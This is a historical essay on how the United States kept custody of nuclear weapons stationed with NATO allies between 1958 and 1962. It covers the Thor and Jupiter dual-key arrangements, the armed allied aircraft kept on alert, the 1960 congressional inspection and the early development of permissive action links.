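The 1968 directive required enough guards at foreign sites to protect the weapons until reinforcements arrived or other personnel could evacuate or destroy them. Custodians who could not hold a weapon might still destroy it, which meant wrecking it so that a captor could not use it. Anyone with custody of a weapon had to be armed and to use whatever force was necessary to prevent its loss. The larger reinforcements practised twice a year, together with an evacuation or destruction exercise. Convoys travelling off base by road or rail needed enough people to destroy their own cargo.

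Removing the arming plugs would not have been enough, because an attacker would still have had the nuclear material, could have studied the design, and might eventually have found a way to make the weapon work. The members of Congress who visited in 1960 wanted the United States to be better equipped for emergency evacuation. In 1961 President Kennedy's staff were asking how custodians could destroy weapons in time to prevent their capture, and how to protect secret design information if the attack came from "internal elements of host nations".

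Deciding when to destroy the warheads would have been difficult. The directive provided for destruction only "if authorized", but left commanders the authority to depart from its standards in an emergency. A commander who acted too early would disarm an ally that was under attack and might be about to receive a release order, while one who waited for permission over a failing communications line might lose the warheads.

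Evacuation raised a different problem, because at a site like Flensburg the trucks belonged to the German army. This might have worked well in a Soviet invasion, since the Germans would have wanted to keep the warheads out of enemy hands as much as the Americans did. But if the threat had come from German forces, the detachment would have depended on those same forces for transport. Its American military support came from Bremerhaven, about 150 kilometres away in a straight line, so its soldiers might have had to destroy the weapons before help could arrive.

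## Thor and Jupiter missiles: two keys for one launch

Thor and Jupiter were American ballistic missiles with a range of about 1,500 miles, enough to reach the Soviet Union from Europe. The Thors went to Britain and the Jupiters to Italy and Turkey. The complete warhead stayed on the missile, and an American officer held a key that the crew needed to launch it. The term "dual key" comes from this arrangement. Custodians of the Nike Hercules instead held back an arming plug or igniter.

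### Thor in Britain

Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, and President Eisenhower agreed in principle on the Thor deployment when they met in Bermuda in March 1957. Macmillan told Parliament on 1 April that Britain would own the rockets and that only British personnel could fire them. According to the Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*, he added that the Americans, who controlled the warheads, would have "negative control", meaning they could prevent a launch but not carry one out alone.

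The United States wanted a veto because American law did not allow Britain to possess the warheads. The British government wanted one because the Labour opposition was attacking it for knowing and controlling too little of what American nuclear forces did in Britain. According to Twigge and Scott's *The Other Other Missiles of October* (2000), the British asked for a paragraph that would "at least appear to give the UK some physical control" over any Thors on American bases. By late January 1958, the two sides had a draft technical agreement that set out a two-key procedure for the first time.

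The US and UK governments signed the main agreement on 22 February 1958. It required a joint decision for any launch, and in June officials worked out how the two leaders would reach one. Under the procedures in the two governments' *Report to the President and the Prime Minister* (1958), the president and the prime minister would speak personally. Their orders would then travel down separate lines, neither of which passed through SACEUR. The American order would go from Strategic Air Command, which ran the US Air Force's nuclear bombers, through its 7th Air Division in Britain to the missile squadrons. The British order would go from the Air Ministry through Bomber Command, the part of the Royal Air Force (RAF) that would operate the missiles.

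The RAF received 60 Thors, each with a warhead of 1.44 megatons, about a hundred times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. It formed twenty squadrons of three missiles each and spread them over four main bases and sixteen smaller sites, all in eastern England and the east Midlands. The first missile arrived at RAF Feltwell, in Norfolk, in September 1958. Bomber Command declared an initial operational capability in June 1959 and completed the deployment in April 1960.

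Each group of five squadrons had about 1,000 RAF officers and men. A launch crew consisted of an RAF launch control officer, a console operator, technicians and a US Air Force authentication officer, who held the American key. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the American detachment at Feltwell kept and maintained the warheads, received American release orders, ran US Air Force communications and trained the British. The custodians therefore had their own communications link to the people who would authorize a launch. The Atomic Energy Commission's detachments at American bases had mostly lacked one.

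### The countdown

A Thor normally lay on its side in a shelter, without fuel. The RAF launch control officer began the countdown by turning his key to "Start", and an automatic sequence of about fifteen minutes followed. The Harrington Museum divides it into five phases:

1. The equipment checked itself and the targeting data, and aligned the guidance system.
2. The shelter rolled back and the missile rose to a vertical position.
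3. Kerosene and liquid oxygen flowed into the tanks.
4. The missile switched to its own power supply, and the American officer turned his key from "Peace" to "War", which armed the warhead.
5. The tanks came up to pressure and the engines started.

Twigge and Scott, relying on a former launch control officer, say the keys were turned in the fifth phase, after the crew had received authenticated launch codes. The difference matters little for custody. In both accounts the American key came after fuelling, which fits a safety rule of the time against fuelling a fully armed missile. The museum adds that the countdown could not proceed to launch until the American had turned his key. The guidance system then sent the warhead a final arming signal in flight.

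A British crew could therefore complete most of the launch sequence without any American decision, and could pause along the way. After the second phase, the missile was upright but unfuelled, about eight minutes from launch. After the third, it was fuelled and about two minutes from launch. The crew could hold the fuelled missile for only two hours, because the liquid oxygen gradually froze components, and the missile then needed six hours to recover.

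The original plan had included a much larger barrier to launch. The Americans would have stored the warheads centrally and brought them out only when the international situation worsened. But a Thor would then have taken 57 hours to become operational if its warhead was at Lakenheath, an air base in Suffolk, or 24 hours if it was at one of the main missile bases. With the warhead already fitted, the missile could be ready in fifteen minutes. British intelligence expected no more than 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, so missiles with their warheads in storage might have been useless. Senator Symington heard about the delays at a briefing in Britain and threatened to raise them in Congress.

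The RAF wanted the warheads fitted too. Ministers hesitated, partly because lightning might strike an armed missile and set off an explosion, although their advisers thought this extremely unlikely. Ministers agreed in May 1960. Until then, anyone planning an unauthorized launch would have had to get warheads out of an American store and spend many hours installing them, which left plenty of time for someone to notice. Once the warheads were fitted, the main obstacle to an unauthorized launch was one officer with his key.

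### Jupiter in Italy and Turkey

The United States deployed 30 Jupiters in Italy and 15 in Turkey. The Department of Defense defended the Jupiters and the Thors before Congress on the same grounds. The agreements between the governments provided for joint control of the missile, several steps before launch required the American detachment's knowledge and participation, and an American custodian controlled the launch itself.

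The Thor and Jupiter arrangements differed mainly in their chain of command. SACEUR commanded both the Jupiters and their American custodians, so the order to fire a Jupiter and the order to release its warhead would both have passed through him. A mistake by SACEUR or his headquarters could have reached both key holders at once. If Bomber Command had mistakenly ordered a Thor launch, the missile still could not have flown without a matching American order.

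The Jupiters also attracted less public debate than the Thors, and even close allies knew little about them. On 28 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, Macmillan's private secretary asked the White House whether Turks or Americans manned the missiles in Turkey. He assumed that the warheads were "under the key of the cupboard".

### Joint control or full possession

Keeping a Thor's warhead fitted contradicted the Defense Department's 1958 assurance that nuclear components would stay separate from their missiles. The department answered that storing a vital part separately would delay the launch too much and might even make the system less safe. It conceded that the two keys gave the two countries joint control of the missile, but argued that the American custodian's overriding power to prevent a launch amounted to "full possession" of the warhead, which the law required.

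Senator Anderson attacked this reasoning in a letter to Secretary of State Christian Herter on 16 May 1960. He argued that if a firing key was the only real American control, the ally could equally claim exclusive custody, because it had a firing key too. James Ramey, who worked for the Joint Committee (JCAE), reached a similar conclusion in his 1960 paper *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*. He thought the United States had joint custody or joint possession "at the most".

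Anderson's argument undermines the department's test, because a veto over launch cannot prove full possession if two countries have one. The department could have made a better case by noting that the keys did different things. The British key started a British rocket, while the American key armed an American warhead that American technicians maintained. Britain's power to block a launch gave it no right to open or remove the warhead.

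Even this would not have shown that American possession was complete. The warhead sat on a missile that the RAF owned and operated, at an RAF station, among RAF personnel. The department also treated the power to prevent a launch, which is a form of control, as possession. "Joint possession" was a fairer description, but it was awkward for the department because the Atomic Energy Act banned foreign possession. Anderson proposed legislation to permit joint possession openly, subject to congressional approval, but the administration did not ask for a change in the law.

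Ramey accepted that there might be good technical and military reasons for the two keys, but he objected to how the executive branch had introduced them. By his account, the committee received no official information about the system until it asked. Officials had let newspaper correspondents tour a Thor base, and in February 1960 a magazine published photographs of the keys. The department still classified the arrangement as secret. Ramey suspected a deliberate campaign to popularize it while secrecy rules kept members of Congress from discussing it freely.

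Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, believed in February 1961 that the American military had been "operating illegally" with some of the weapons it had placed beside allied forces. But he thought the United States seemed to be following legal procedures with the British Thors.

### How easily a host could have taken the second key

Twigge and Scott report, on the word of a former RAF squadron leader, that in 1960 an RAF launch control officer accidentally armed a Thor by leaning on the American keyway. The missile did not launch, but while the fault existed, the American half of the system could fail by accident, without the "act of force" in NATO's definition of custody. The manufacturer and the US Air Force immediately began correcting the fault on all the missiles.

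Another former launch control officer recalled that finding ways around the two keys was "a game we all played". Twigge and Scott judge that the game had a constructive purpose, and they know of no RAF crew that considered an unauthorized launch. Still, they think it "perhaps not impossible" that a British crew could have armed its missiles in a crisis. They consider it virtually inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British veto, because only one American took part in a launch. This also made the American veto vulnerable, because a British officer who refused to turn his key had a whole squadron around him, while an American had to hold out alone until his detachment came to help, if it was close enough.

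How well the American key holder protected his key therefore mattered. The best-known story of carelessness comes from the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern*, the record of a 1961 briefing for Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who was reviewing NATO policy. Marvin Stern, a Defense Department official who had studied the safety of strategic weapons, said that a congressman had found the American key hanging on a control room wall. Stern told the story to show that the "two key" theory was fallible.

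The record contains only one sentence about the story, without naming the congressman or the country, and Stern does not seem to have seen the key himself. The story is plausible, since members of the Joint Committee had toured European nuclear sites a few months earlier, but one second-hand report cannot establish how often custodians left their keys unsecured. The launch control officer who talked of the game said that the American key at the Thor sites normally stayed locked in a safe. Leaving the key on the wall may have been a lapse at one of these sites, or the key may have belonged to a Jupiter missile.

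If a key did hang on a wall, someone from the host country could have taken it without confronting an American. A safe would have forced him to break in or get the combination, but it would not have been enough against a host army that had decided to seize the site. To guard against this, Ramey suggested that an international NATO force, with officers and men from all the member countries, should share custody with an American force large enough to protect the warheads. The host would then have neither the incentive nor the means to take the American key in a "military coup".

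Ramey's proposal would have made seizure harder, because the host would have had to attack several allies at once. It would also have required many more troops, and he did not explain how the international force would take part in a release without slowing it down. The Joint Committee soon recommended another remedy, a coded lock on the weapon itself, for every American nuclear weapon in NATO Europe, but the Thors never received one.

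### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for several days an American attack on the island seemed likely. By Saturday 27 October, probably the most dangerous day of the crisis, 59 of the 60 Thors and 37 of the 45 Jupiters were ready to launch at fifteen minutes' notice, according to Scott's *Bomber Command and the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

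Macmillan had told the head of the RAF that morning that he wanted Bomber Command ready to act if necessary, but not alerted. At one o'clock its commander, Air Marshal Sir Kenneth Cross, ordered a precautionary alert, which he could do without asking a politician. About 39 Thors were normally at high readiness, and he raised the number to 59 by telephone.

Twigge and Scott find that Cross stayed within his authority. He apparently did not consult the Americans before alerting the missiles, although he knew that their officers at the sites would notice and that the 7th Air Division would report to Strategic Air Command. American records give no sign that senior officials in Washington knew about the higher British alert. Cross later said that nobody at Strategic Air Command had answered his calls during the crisis, but one of his staff officers described continuous contact.

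The American key thus let Washington veto a launch of the Thors but not the preparations for one. During the crisis the American officers took their keys out of the safes and wore them around their necks, as the British did. This saved time and made it harder to take a key unnoticed, but it also meant that anyone willing to overpower an officer no longer had to get into a safe. There is some evidence, which historians dispute, that crews raised a number of Thors upright, eight minutes from launch.

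Macmillan thought the Thors might also help end the crisis. On 26 October he offered to immobilize them under United Nations supervision during negotiations, if this would help the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, save face. Kennedy did not take up the offer. Instead, he secretly promised Khrushchev that he would withdraw the Jupiters from Turkey. Britain had already decided that summer to retire the Thors, and the last one went out of service in August 1963.

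Kennedy was more worried about who might fire the Jupiters. If he attacked Cuba, the Soviet Union might strike the missiles in Turkey in return, and the men at the sites might assume that a general war had begun and fire. The History News Network's *The President Makes Certain that His Orders Have Been Carried Out* reports that on 20 October he told Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, to have the Joint Chiefs of Staff send new orders to the Americans at the Turkish bases. They were not to fire, even under attack, without his personal authorization.

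Two days later Nitze reported that the Chiefs considered a new order unnecessary. The existing instructions prohibited a launch without the president's order, and the Chiefs thought another message would compromise those instructions. But they had also pointed out that a Soviet nuclear attack on NATO required carrying out the European Defense Plan immediately. When Kennedy asked what that was, Nitze said it meant nuclear war. Kennedy told him to send the order anyway.

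Within an hour General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, sent an urgent message to SACEUR about the Jupiters in Turkey and Italy. Nobody was to fire them without the president's specific authorization. If the sites came under attack and anyone tried to fire the missiles, the American custodians were to destroy them or make them inoperable.

The Chiefs had a reasonable point, since a custodian who receives the same prohibition twice may wonder whether the first one was binding. There is also no evidence that any American at the Jupiter sites intended to disobey. But in the same reply, the Chiefs had told Kennedy both that nothing could be launched without his order and that an attack required the war plan to begin at once. An officer at a missile site, under bombardment and out of touch with Washington, might have remembered only the requirement to begin the war plan.

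Kennedy was therefore treating the American custodians as a possible source of an unauthorized launch. The two keys gave little protection against this. They could stop one officer from acting alone, but a Turk and an American at the same site would have seen the same explosions and might have drawn the same wrong conclusion. If the American was ready to turn his key without an order, only the Turkish officer could still prevent the launch, and he had little reason to refuse when his country was under attack.

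Taylor's message also made the American custodians' job harder. Until then, a custodian mainly had to withhold his key to prevent a launch. Now he also had to wreck the missile if someone bypassed the key or took it from him, possibly while the host's soldiers were trying to stop him. Kennedy still had to rely on him to obey an order that came through SACEUR, the commander responsible for carrying out NATO's war plan.

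## Armed allied aircraft on alert and the congressional inspection of 1960

An allied pilot whose aircraft already carried an American bomb could take off without an American's help, whereas a British crew could not launch a Thor missile until an American turned his key. From 1960 some NATO air forces kept aircraft armed with American bombs on alert around the clock, and the main obstacle to an unauthorized flight was a handful of Americans on the airfield.

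### Two aircraft per squadron

In January 1960 General Lauris Norstad, then SACEUR, decided to put part of NATO's strike force on quick reaction alert, with complete nuclear weapons aboard. He authorized two aircraft per squadron at fifteen minutes' notice for the allies he believed capable of it. The aircraft were F-84Fs and F-100s, American-built fighter-bombers flown by allied pilots. The procedures took effect that July.

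The rest of a squadron's weapons stayed in the custodians' storage site, although Norstad could have more loaded in periods of tension. Under his rules, which the Department of Defense quotes, an American custodian had to keep every weapon "under his control" until release, and no armed aircraft could fly before then. The quoted rules do not specify how one custodian on the ground was to control a bomb attached to an allied aircraft.

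The department argued that the alert was needed because allies could help defend NATO only if they got the weapons in time. It thought that well-trained allied forces should be about as ready as American ones. *General Norstad's Visit to Volkel Air Force Base, The Netherlands* (1961), a record of his trip that March, gives an idea of the delay he wanted to avoid. Without warning, one squadron there needed five and a half hours to get 18 aircraft into the air, and a conventional squadron needed three and a quarter. The slower squadron was presumably the one with the nuclear role. In a surprise attack, its two aircraft that were already loaded might have been the only ones to escape.

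Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, described one alert site at the February 1961 briefing for Acheson. The US State Department has removed the country's name from its record of the briefing. Two F-84Fs stood inside a fence, ready to take off within five minutes, and a single American serviceman there had custody of both weapons. Four guards, evidently from the host country, stood outside the fence. An American officer sat beside a telephone in the pilots' ready room.

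The officer would hear of a release first, but the serviceman had to keep the aircraft from leaving without one. If a pilot ran out and announced that the order had come, the serviceman would have needed to check with the officer, who was elsewhere, surrounded by allied pilots. The serviceman also had two aircraft to watch and no other American beside him to notice a mistake or help him resist. In the same briefing, Wiesner mentioned a four-hour communications delay, apparently in another country. With such a delay, a crew that could take off in five minutes might have waited hours for permission, and its commander would have had a strong reason not to wait.

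Wiesner thought it clear that if the allied airmen "were so minded they could take off" with the weapons. He said the United States was violating the law in how it kept the bombs on these two aircraft, although the deletions hide exactly what he objected to. He also told Acheson that Representative Chet Holifield, who had been pressing the same complaint from Congress, was partly right and did not deserve to be treated as an obstructor.

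### The Genie rocket

Holifield's committee had first taken up armed allied aircraft when the Eisenhower administration proposed to provide Genie, a nuclear air-to-air rocket for use against bombers, for Britain's Lightning interceptors. The interceptors would have stood on alert in peacetime. If the American commander-in-chief in Europe confirmed a state of maximum readiness, they could have taken off with their rockets to meet an attacker, under authority derived from the president.

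Norstad's fighter-bombers were supposed to stay on the ground until release, so a custodian could remain beside the bomb until someone had decided on war. An interceptor, however, has to be in the air before the enemy bombers arrive. Once it had left the runway, no American would have been near the warhead, and the warhead's use would have depended on the pilot obeying his rules of engagement. The executive branch maintained that the United States would still have custody if it had screened those rules carefully.

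According to a State Department appraisal from about February 1961, the administration put the arrangement into a secret agreement partly to protect information about the weapon. It also wanted to hide from other allies how closely it was working with the British, and to avoid trouble with the right wing of the Conservative Party and the left wing of Labour.

Livingston Merchant, a senior State Department official, defended the plan before the Joint Committee in a closed hearing on 2 February 1960. He stressed that Britain was responsible for the air defence of the whole country, including the American forces stationed there. According to the department's own appraisal, his testimony "blurred as much as possible" the difference between actual hostilities and readiness to meet a surprise attack.

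The committee asked whether the president could give up physical control of a weapon before an enemy had attacked, and it defined an attack as the actual firing of a weapon, or dropping of a bomb, on allied forces or territory. Under this definition, British interceptors could not have carried Genies until the first bombs had fallen, which would have made the rocket nearly useless against a surprise raid. But if a declaration of readiness was enough to release the weapons, allied pilots could have taken off with American warheads because of a false radar warning, while both countries were still at peace.

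In late 1959 the committee had already asked the administration to delay the programme, which lapsed for lack of money in the summer of 1960. Nobody had settled the legal question when Norstad's fighter-bombers went on alert.

### Three positions on custody

Holifield, the acting chairman at the February hearing, accepted that the United States could keep custody of a weapon on a parked aircraft, which he considered almost equal to having a soldier guard a storage bunker. But he said he had no doubt that, "after the wheels are up", the president lacked constitutional authority to let go of the weapon unless hostilities had broken out.

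His test was easy to apply, because anyone could see whether an aircraft had taken off, and it allowed NATO nearly all the readiness it wanted from its fighter-bombers. But it depended on the Americans on the ground being able to keep the aircraft there. At the site Wiesner described, an allied pilot could have ended American custody at any time by taking off.

Senator Anderson thought the United States had already lost exclusive custody of weapons by attaching them to allied aircraft, as he thought it had with the Thors. His bill would have permitted joint possession with the approval of Congress. It would also have let the Defense Department transfer weapons to allies outright once war or hostilities had begun, or once the president had publicly declared a national emergency. Anderson was offering to make the alert lawful in return for a chance to examine it first.

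The Defense and State Departments maintained that American custody lasted until release. Defense argued that how much possession the United States could exercise depended on the weapon's characteristics and the time available to prepare it. A custodian could hold back a vital part if he had several hours' warning, but might only be able to stand guard if he had a few minutes. State agreed that the arrangements for armed aircraft on the ground were adequate. It added that once an enemy attack was imminent, the president had the constitutional authority to let the aircraft take off with the weapons.

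This view has some merit. The Atomic Energy Act does not require a possessor to be stronger than everyone around him, and a man still possesses his car even if a neighbour could steal it. An allied pilot who flew off without permission would have been taking a weapon that both governments recognized as American.

Defense's argument was flawed because it set no lower limit on what counted as possession. Every reduction in reaction time would justify a weaker form, until a lone serviceman satisfied the same law that had once required a locked vault. The department had also not prescribed minimum standards for custody of weapons on quick reaction alert. It let the commands propose arrangements that suited the reaction times they needed, and the Joint Chiefs and the secretary of defense were then supposed to examine the proposals in detail.

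Anderson and the administration largely agreed on the facts but disagreed over whether to describe them to Congress as joint possession. In December 1960 the State Department told the committee that a bill on the subject would be undesirable because it would limit American freedom of action. This was probably the administration's real motive. The executive branch could interpret the law as long as it remained unclear, but a new law would have come with conditions.

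### Fifteen installations in eight countries

In November and December 1960, Holifield led a subcommittee to Europe to inspect the weapons. He, Senator Wallace Bennett and Representatives Craig Hosmer, Wayne Aspinall and Jack Westland visited 15 nuclear installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. A member of the Atomic Energy Commission went with them, as did the physicist Harold Agnew, a consultant to the committee who proposed an electronic lock for the weapons.

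Before the tour, Holifield had been willing to treat a guard beside a parked aircraft as custody. Afterward, the subcommittee reported "serious doubt" that the limited American possession of weapons "on planes on the pad" was consistent with section 92, a position close to Anderson's. It called the existing custody system "fictional". In September 1962, according to the transcript of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Executive Session* (1962), Holifield recalled that he had seen "just a token custody" and that, for practical purposes, the Americans had turned the weapons over to friendly nations.

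He worried about theft by insiders, and spoke of a "Colonel's Revolt" and of sabotage and espionage in countries where the government was unstable or Communists had influence. The communications also alarmed him, since one base depended on commercial and local telephone lines to reach Norstad in Paris. If those lines failed, an officer waiting by the telephone for a release order would not receive it.

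The subcommittee sent its report to the president in February 1961. Many of its recommendations would have made the custodians less dependent on their hosts:

- At least two American guards should accompany every weapon in transit, whatever protection the host provided.
- American vehicles should always be available to evacuate the warheads, and the custodians should have their own means of destroying them.
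- The United States should have a complete communications network in addition to NATO's, in case political indecision in an emergency altered the signals.
- The Americans in Europe should include more people trained to deal with a nuclear accident.

The report also set out six ways of holding the weapons in future:

1. The United States could possess and guard everything itself.
2. It could go back to keeping warheads apart from aircraft and missiles, as its witnesses had promised in 1958.
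3. It could continue the "fictional" arrangement.
4. It could share possession openly with NATO as a body, through multinational units.
5. It could transfer the weapons, or control of them, to an independent NATO force.
6. It could transfer weapons to individual allies on terms that varied by country.

The second option would have restored the separation that Congress thought it had approved, but it would have ended the fifteen-minute alert. The fourth and fifth would have reduced the power of any one host but required a new law and considerable agreement among the allies about who could order an attack. The subcommittee advised either stopping the existing system or asking Congress to authorize it after hearings and debate.

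The State Department's appraisal was unfriendly. Its author complained that the members had "found what many of them hoped to find" and seemed to trust only Britain with land-based nuclear weapons. The second complaint is partly justified. The subcommittee judged the politics of Italy and Turkey as well as their physical security, and it wanted to stop the construction of Jupiter sites in Turkey and offer NATO Polaris missiles instead. It also feared that allies might hinder a nuclear attack that the United States wanted to make on its own. But the first complaint does not fit Holifield very well, since he had defended the custody of parked aircraft before he went. Wiesner's description of the alert site also supports the subcommittee's findings, although he may have taken it from them.

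### The Joint Chiefs' reply

The Joint Chiefs of Staff answered the criticisms of the stockpile in the spring of 1961. John Pender, a State Department lawyer, analysed their papers that July in *Atomic Stockpiles* (1961), a memorandum to the department's legal adviser. The Chiefs held that operational readiness ruled out absolute security. They weighed military needs against trust among NATO members, faith in command and discipline, the requirements of American law, and international politics, and concluded that the programme was in good order and needed no changes.

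Pender accepted that somebody had to strike a balance, but he objected that the military alone was deciding how much each consideration counted. He thought the military should state what readiness required and leave others to decide how much legal or diplomatic risk to accept for it, with the president settling disagreements. He pointed out, for example, that the Chiefs had justified atomic weapons on alert for certain Turkish forces on political grounds, without referring the question to the State Department. He also noticed phrases such as "adequately safe, within the limits of the operational requirements", from which an outsider could not tell how much safety had been given up.

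The Chiefs had considered that an enemy might capture weapons, and said that custodians had the knowledge and equipment to destroy the weapons before that happened. Pender found no similar statement about seizure by allied forces, although the custodians were supposed to prevent those forces from gaining access to the weapons.

Pender was most disturbed by the general tone of the papers, which gave him the feeling that commanders in the field would use the weapons "almost automatically" if they thought they were under attack, without waiting for the president. His office had a stake in the argument because it wanted a larger say over the stockpile, and an impression of tone is weak evidence of what officers would have done. But his concern matters for the alert aircraft, because an American custodian who shared his commander's view that an attack was sufficient reason to fire would not have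 stopped an allied pilot from taking off.

The alert continued under Kennedy. In May 1961 he approved the year's deployment of weapons but excluded additional weapons for allied forces while his staff studied NATO strategy. He had lifted this restriction by spring 1962, as the memorandum on a *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962) records.

Holifield reported in September 1962 that a recent inspection by the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission had found much better security at the sites and more careful selection of custodians. A member of his committee's staff had been present. The government had also decided not to assign two-stage (thermonuclear) weapons to allied alert forces. Holifield still believed that the aircraft on the runway involved only a "fiction of possession", and that if NATO needed them there, Congress should change the law.

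### Who checked the custodian

Norstad had proposed the NATO stockpile in 1957, and he set its military requirements. He chose which allied squadrons went on alert, and as the American commander in Europe he was also responsible for the custodians who guarded their bombs. However good his judgment, he could hardly be an independent check on his own decisions. The secretary of defense could have provided that check, but the aircraft alert and the mating of warheads to Honest John rockets had both gone ahead without his specific approval.

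In 1960 the State Department told Senator Anderson that its duties included "general supervision" of how the agreements on nuclear weapons were carried out. It could not supervise them, because it had not yet seen the technical arrangements. According to a State Department memorandum of February 1961, the department had assured the Soviet government that the United States kept "exclusive custody" of the weapons for NATO forces before it decided to ask the Defense Department how custody worked.

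In June 1960 the State Department also sent John Millar, the official who handled atomic stockpiles, to tour representative sites. He got as far as Paris, where Norstad objected, and on 6 July the department told Norstad that it would give way. The letters that followed are collected in the department's *John Millar's Trip to Visit NATO Atomic Stockpile Sites* (1960).

Raymond Thurston, a diplomat at NATO's military headquarters, presented Norstad's case against visits by State Department officials. He said that the visits would be noticed and that the allies would wonder what they meant. He argued that the department could get background information from the Pentagon, and that in any case only the military could know from day to day what was happening at a site. He also said that if State Department officials began inspecting, other civilians might want to follow, including the staff of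 the Joint Committee. Thurston added that Norstad would obey a clear instruction agreed by State and Defense.

Merchant had argued that there was no substitute for first-hand observation. The department had to be able to tell other countries that atomic weapons were in American hands, and it had to judge for itself whether an arrangement was legal. The Pentagon could not always help, because the services often left the details to commanders in the field.

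Thurston was right that inspection has limits, since an occasional visitor sees a site only on the day he comes. But by his argument, only the people running the system could judge it. Norstad stopped the tour in the same month that the armed aircraft went on alert. Nothing in the letters suggests that he was hiding the aircraft, and he did not object to Millar's visiting sites that served American forces. But Millar could not have seen at those sites how custody worked beside an allied squadron. Seven months later he attended Acheson's briefing and took the notes on Wiesner's account of the lone serviceman inside the fence.

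By February 1961 the department was considering whether to withdraw once it had signed an agreement, ask to see any further contract that dealt with custody, or supervise the programme and periodically visit sample sites. According to the memorandum, only regular visits would amount to genuine civilian control, because the military would keep pressing for small improvements in readiness that weakened the rules. A few days earlier General Herbert Loper, who handled atomic matters at the Defense Department, had written that overseas commanders, under his own department, were responsible for carrying out custody. The question was still open in July, when Pender suggested that leaving the matter to Defense and the president would be better than continuing as they were.

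Congress had a stronger legal claim to information, but Ramey wrote in 1960 that the Defense Department's procedures provided for reports only on "significant" matters and only after the department had taken final action. The committee had also expected to hear about pending decisions. It knew from the Genie hearing that the administration wanted to arm allied aircraft, but complained that it learned of Norstad's January order only after the alert had begun.

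The committee did not have much formal power over the system either. It could review agreements for cooperation, but the executive branch made most practical arrangements under other kinds of agreement. On 6 January 1961 Holifield asked the administration not to submit a new agreement with Italy until the committee had reconsidered NATO as a whole. He mentioned possible coups and a shortage of custodians. Eisenhower sent the agreement to Congress eleven days later, in the last week of his presidency.

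The inspection itself accomplished more, because five members of Congress saw what Norstad had kept a State Department official from seeing a few months before and could report it directly to the president. General Lyman Lemnitzer, whom Kennedy had chosen to succeed Norstad, told the committee in September 1962 that its recommendations had been very helpful and that he would welcome more visits. Bennett warned him that, without close attention, local pressures could weaken custody until little was left "but a paper".

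Secrecy limited what the members could do with their knowledge. Holifield told Lemnitzer that the committee had not publicized its findings. He also said that most of Congress believed the government was following the letter and intent of the law, when in his view it was evading both.

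## Permissive action links: adding a coded lock to the weapon

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. The United States developed it after Holifield's subcommittee returned from Europe in December 1960 and called American custody of the bombs fictional. Custodians had to keep an arming plug near the weapon so they could insert it in time, but a code could stay in another country until someone sent it.

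The lock also made it harder for the crew to act without a release order. If the order includes the code, the crew cannot use the weapon until the order arrives.

### From safety switch to lock

The lock's hardware grew out of work on preventing accidents. Sandia, the laboratory that engineered the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, was fitting warheads with switches that closed only in the conditions of a real flight, such as a missile's acceleration, so that a handling mistake on the ground would not close them. These switches were no use in demolition munitions, which soldiers put in place by hand. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, recounts how Donald Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, invented an electromechanical switch that closed in response to a particular series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon instead of flight conditions.

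In 1960 two other Sandia engineers, Leon Smith and Don Cotter, gave Harold Agnew a routine briefing on safety components. Agnew ran the weapons division at Los Alamos, and late that year he toured the NATO bases with Holifield's subcommittee. Burr (2014), in *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*, recounts Agnew's later memory of one stop, evidently in West Germany, where he saw American bombs on German fighter-bombers. Agnew asked the young American sentry what he would do if the pilots ran out to take off and nobody had told him it was all right. The sentry was unsure, so Agnew advised him to shoot at the bombs.

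Agnew told the story decades later, but it resembles Wiesner's description of the lone serviceman inside the fence. A coded switch in each bomb would have left the sentry with less to decide, because the pilots could still have taken off but could not have armed the bombs.

Agnew, Cotter and John Foster, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, later proposed hardware to control the use of weapons. The Joint Committee had engaged Agnew and Foster as consultants and asked them in 1960 to look into the idea. Holifield told General Lemnitzer at a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) that Agnew had suggested an electronic device "with a master control held by our own people" in case someone seized the weapons. The Atomic Energy Commissioner on the tour passed the idea on, and the laboratories started work at once.

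### The studies of 1961

Three official committees examined the idea over the following year. Marvin Stern of the Defense Department led the first in the spring of 1961, and retired Air Force General Earle Partridge led the second that summer. The Defense Atomic Support Agency ran the third that winter. According to Stevens, some of the studies recommended no hardware because their members thought guarding the weapons was enough.

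The device was at first called the "prescribed action link". The armed services insisted on "permissive" instead, and Stevens connects the change to the arguments between civilian and military officials at the time. "Prescribed" suggested that somebody outside the military would dictate to commanders, while "permissive" suggested that the device would let them act.

Stern compared two types of lock. A mechanical lock could prevent unauthorized use and make the weapons somewhat safer, but it would not stop commanders in the field from using them too early, presumably because the combination would be close at hand. An electronic lock could stop them, but it was years away. John Pender, the State Department lawyer, analysed Stern's paper alongside the Joint Chiefs' in July 1961. According to the summary of his memorandum that OpEd News reprints, the Chiefs were suspicious of anything that might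 let someone bypass the chain of command. They had some reason to be suspicious, because whoever sent the codes would gain a new power over the weapons. If that person was outside the chain of command, a general with the authority to use a weapon could be unable to unlock it.

The Berlin crisis made the question more pressing, and on 31 August 1961 Kennedy asked that Partridge's group give urgent attention to controlling nuclear weapons in Europe. The group judged the safeguards on weapons under American control to be adequate, but recommended steps to prevent the seizure of those assigned to allied forces. It also wanted the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission to give priority to developing the links. But on 31 October Secretary of State Dean Rusk told Kennedy that the group had not focused on the security of the weapons and that the Defense Department should look into it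 further.

The weapons laboratories made similar proposals in a joint safety report in October 1961. According to the National Security Archive (2022), the report recommended coded controls and a rule that nobody should have access to a weapon alone. Marvin Gustavson of Livermore had written a section promoting a far more elaborate lock than Sandia's. Stevens, who was coordinating the draft, tried to cut the section back. Gustavson said Livermore would withdraw its endorsement if the rewording continued, and the report kept a recommendation to make weapons more resistant to tampering.

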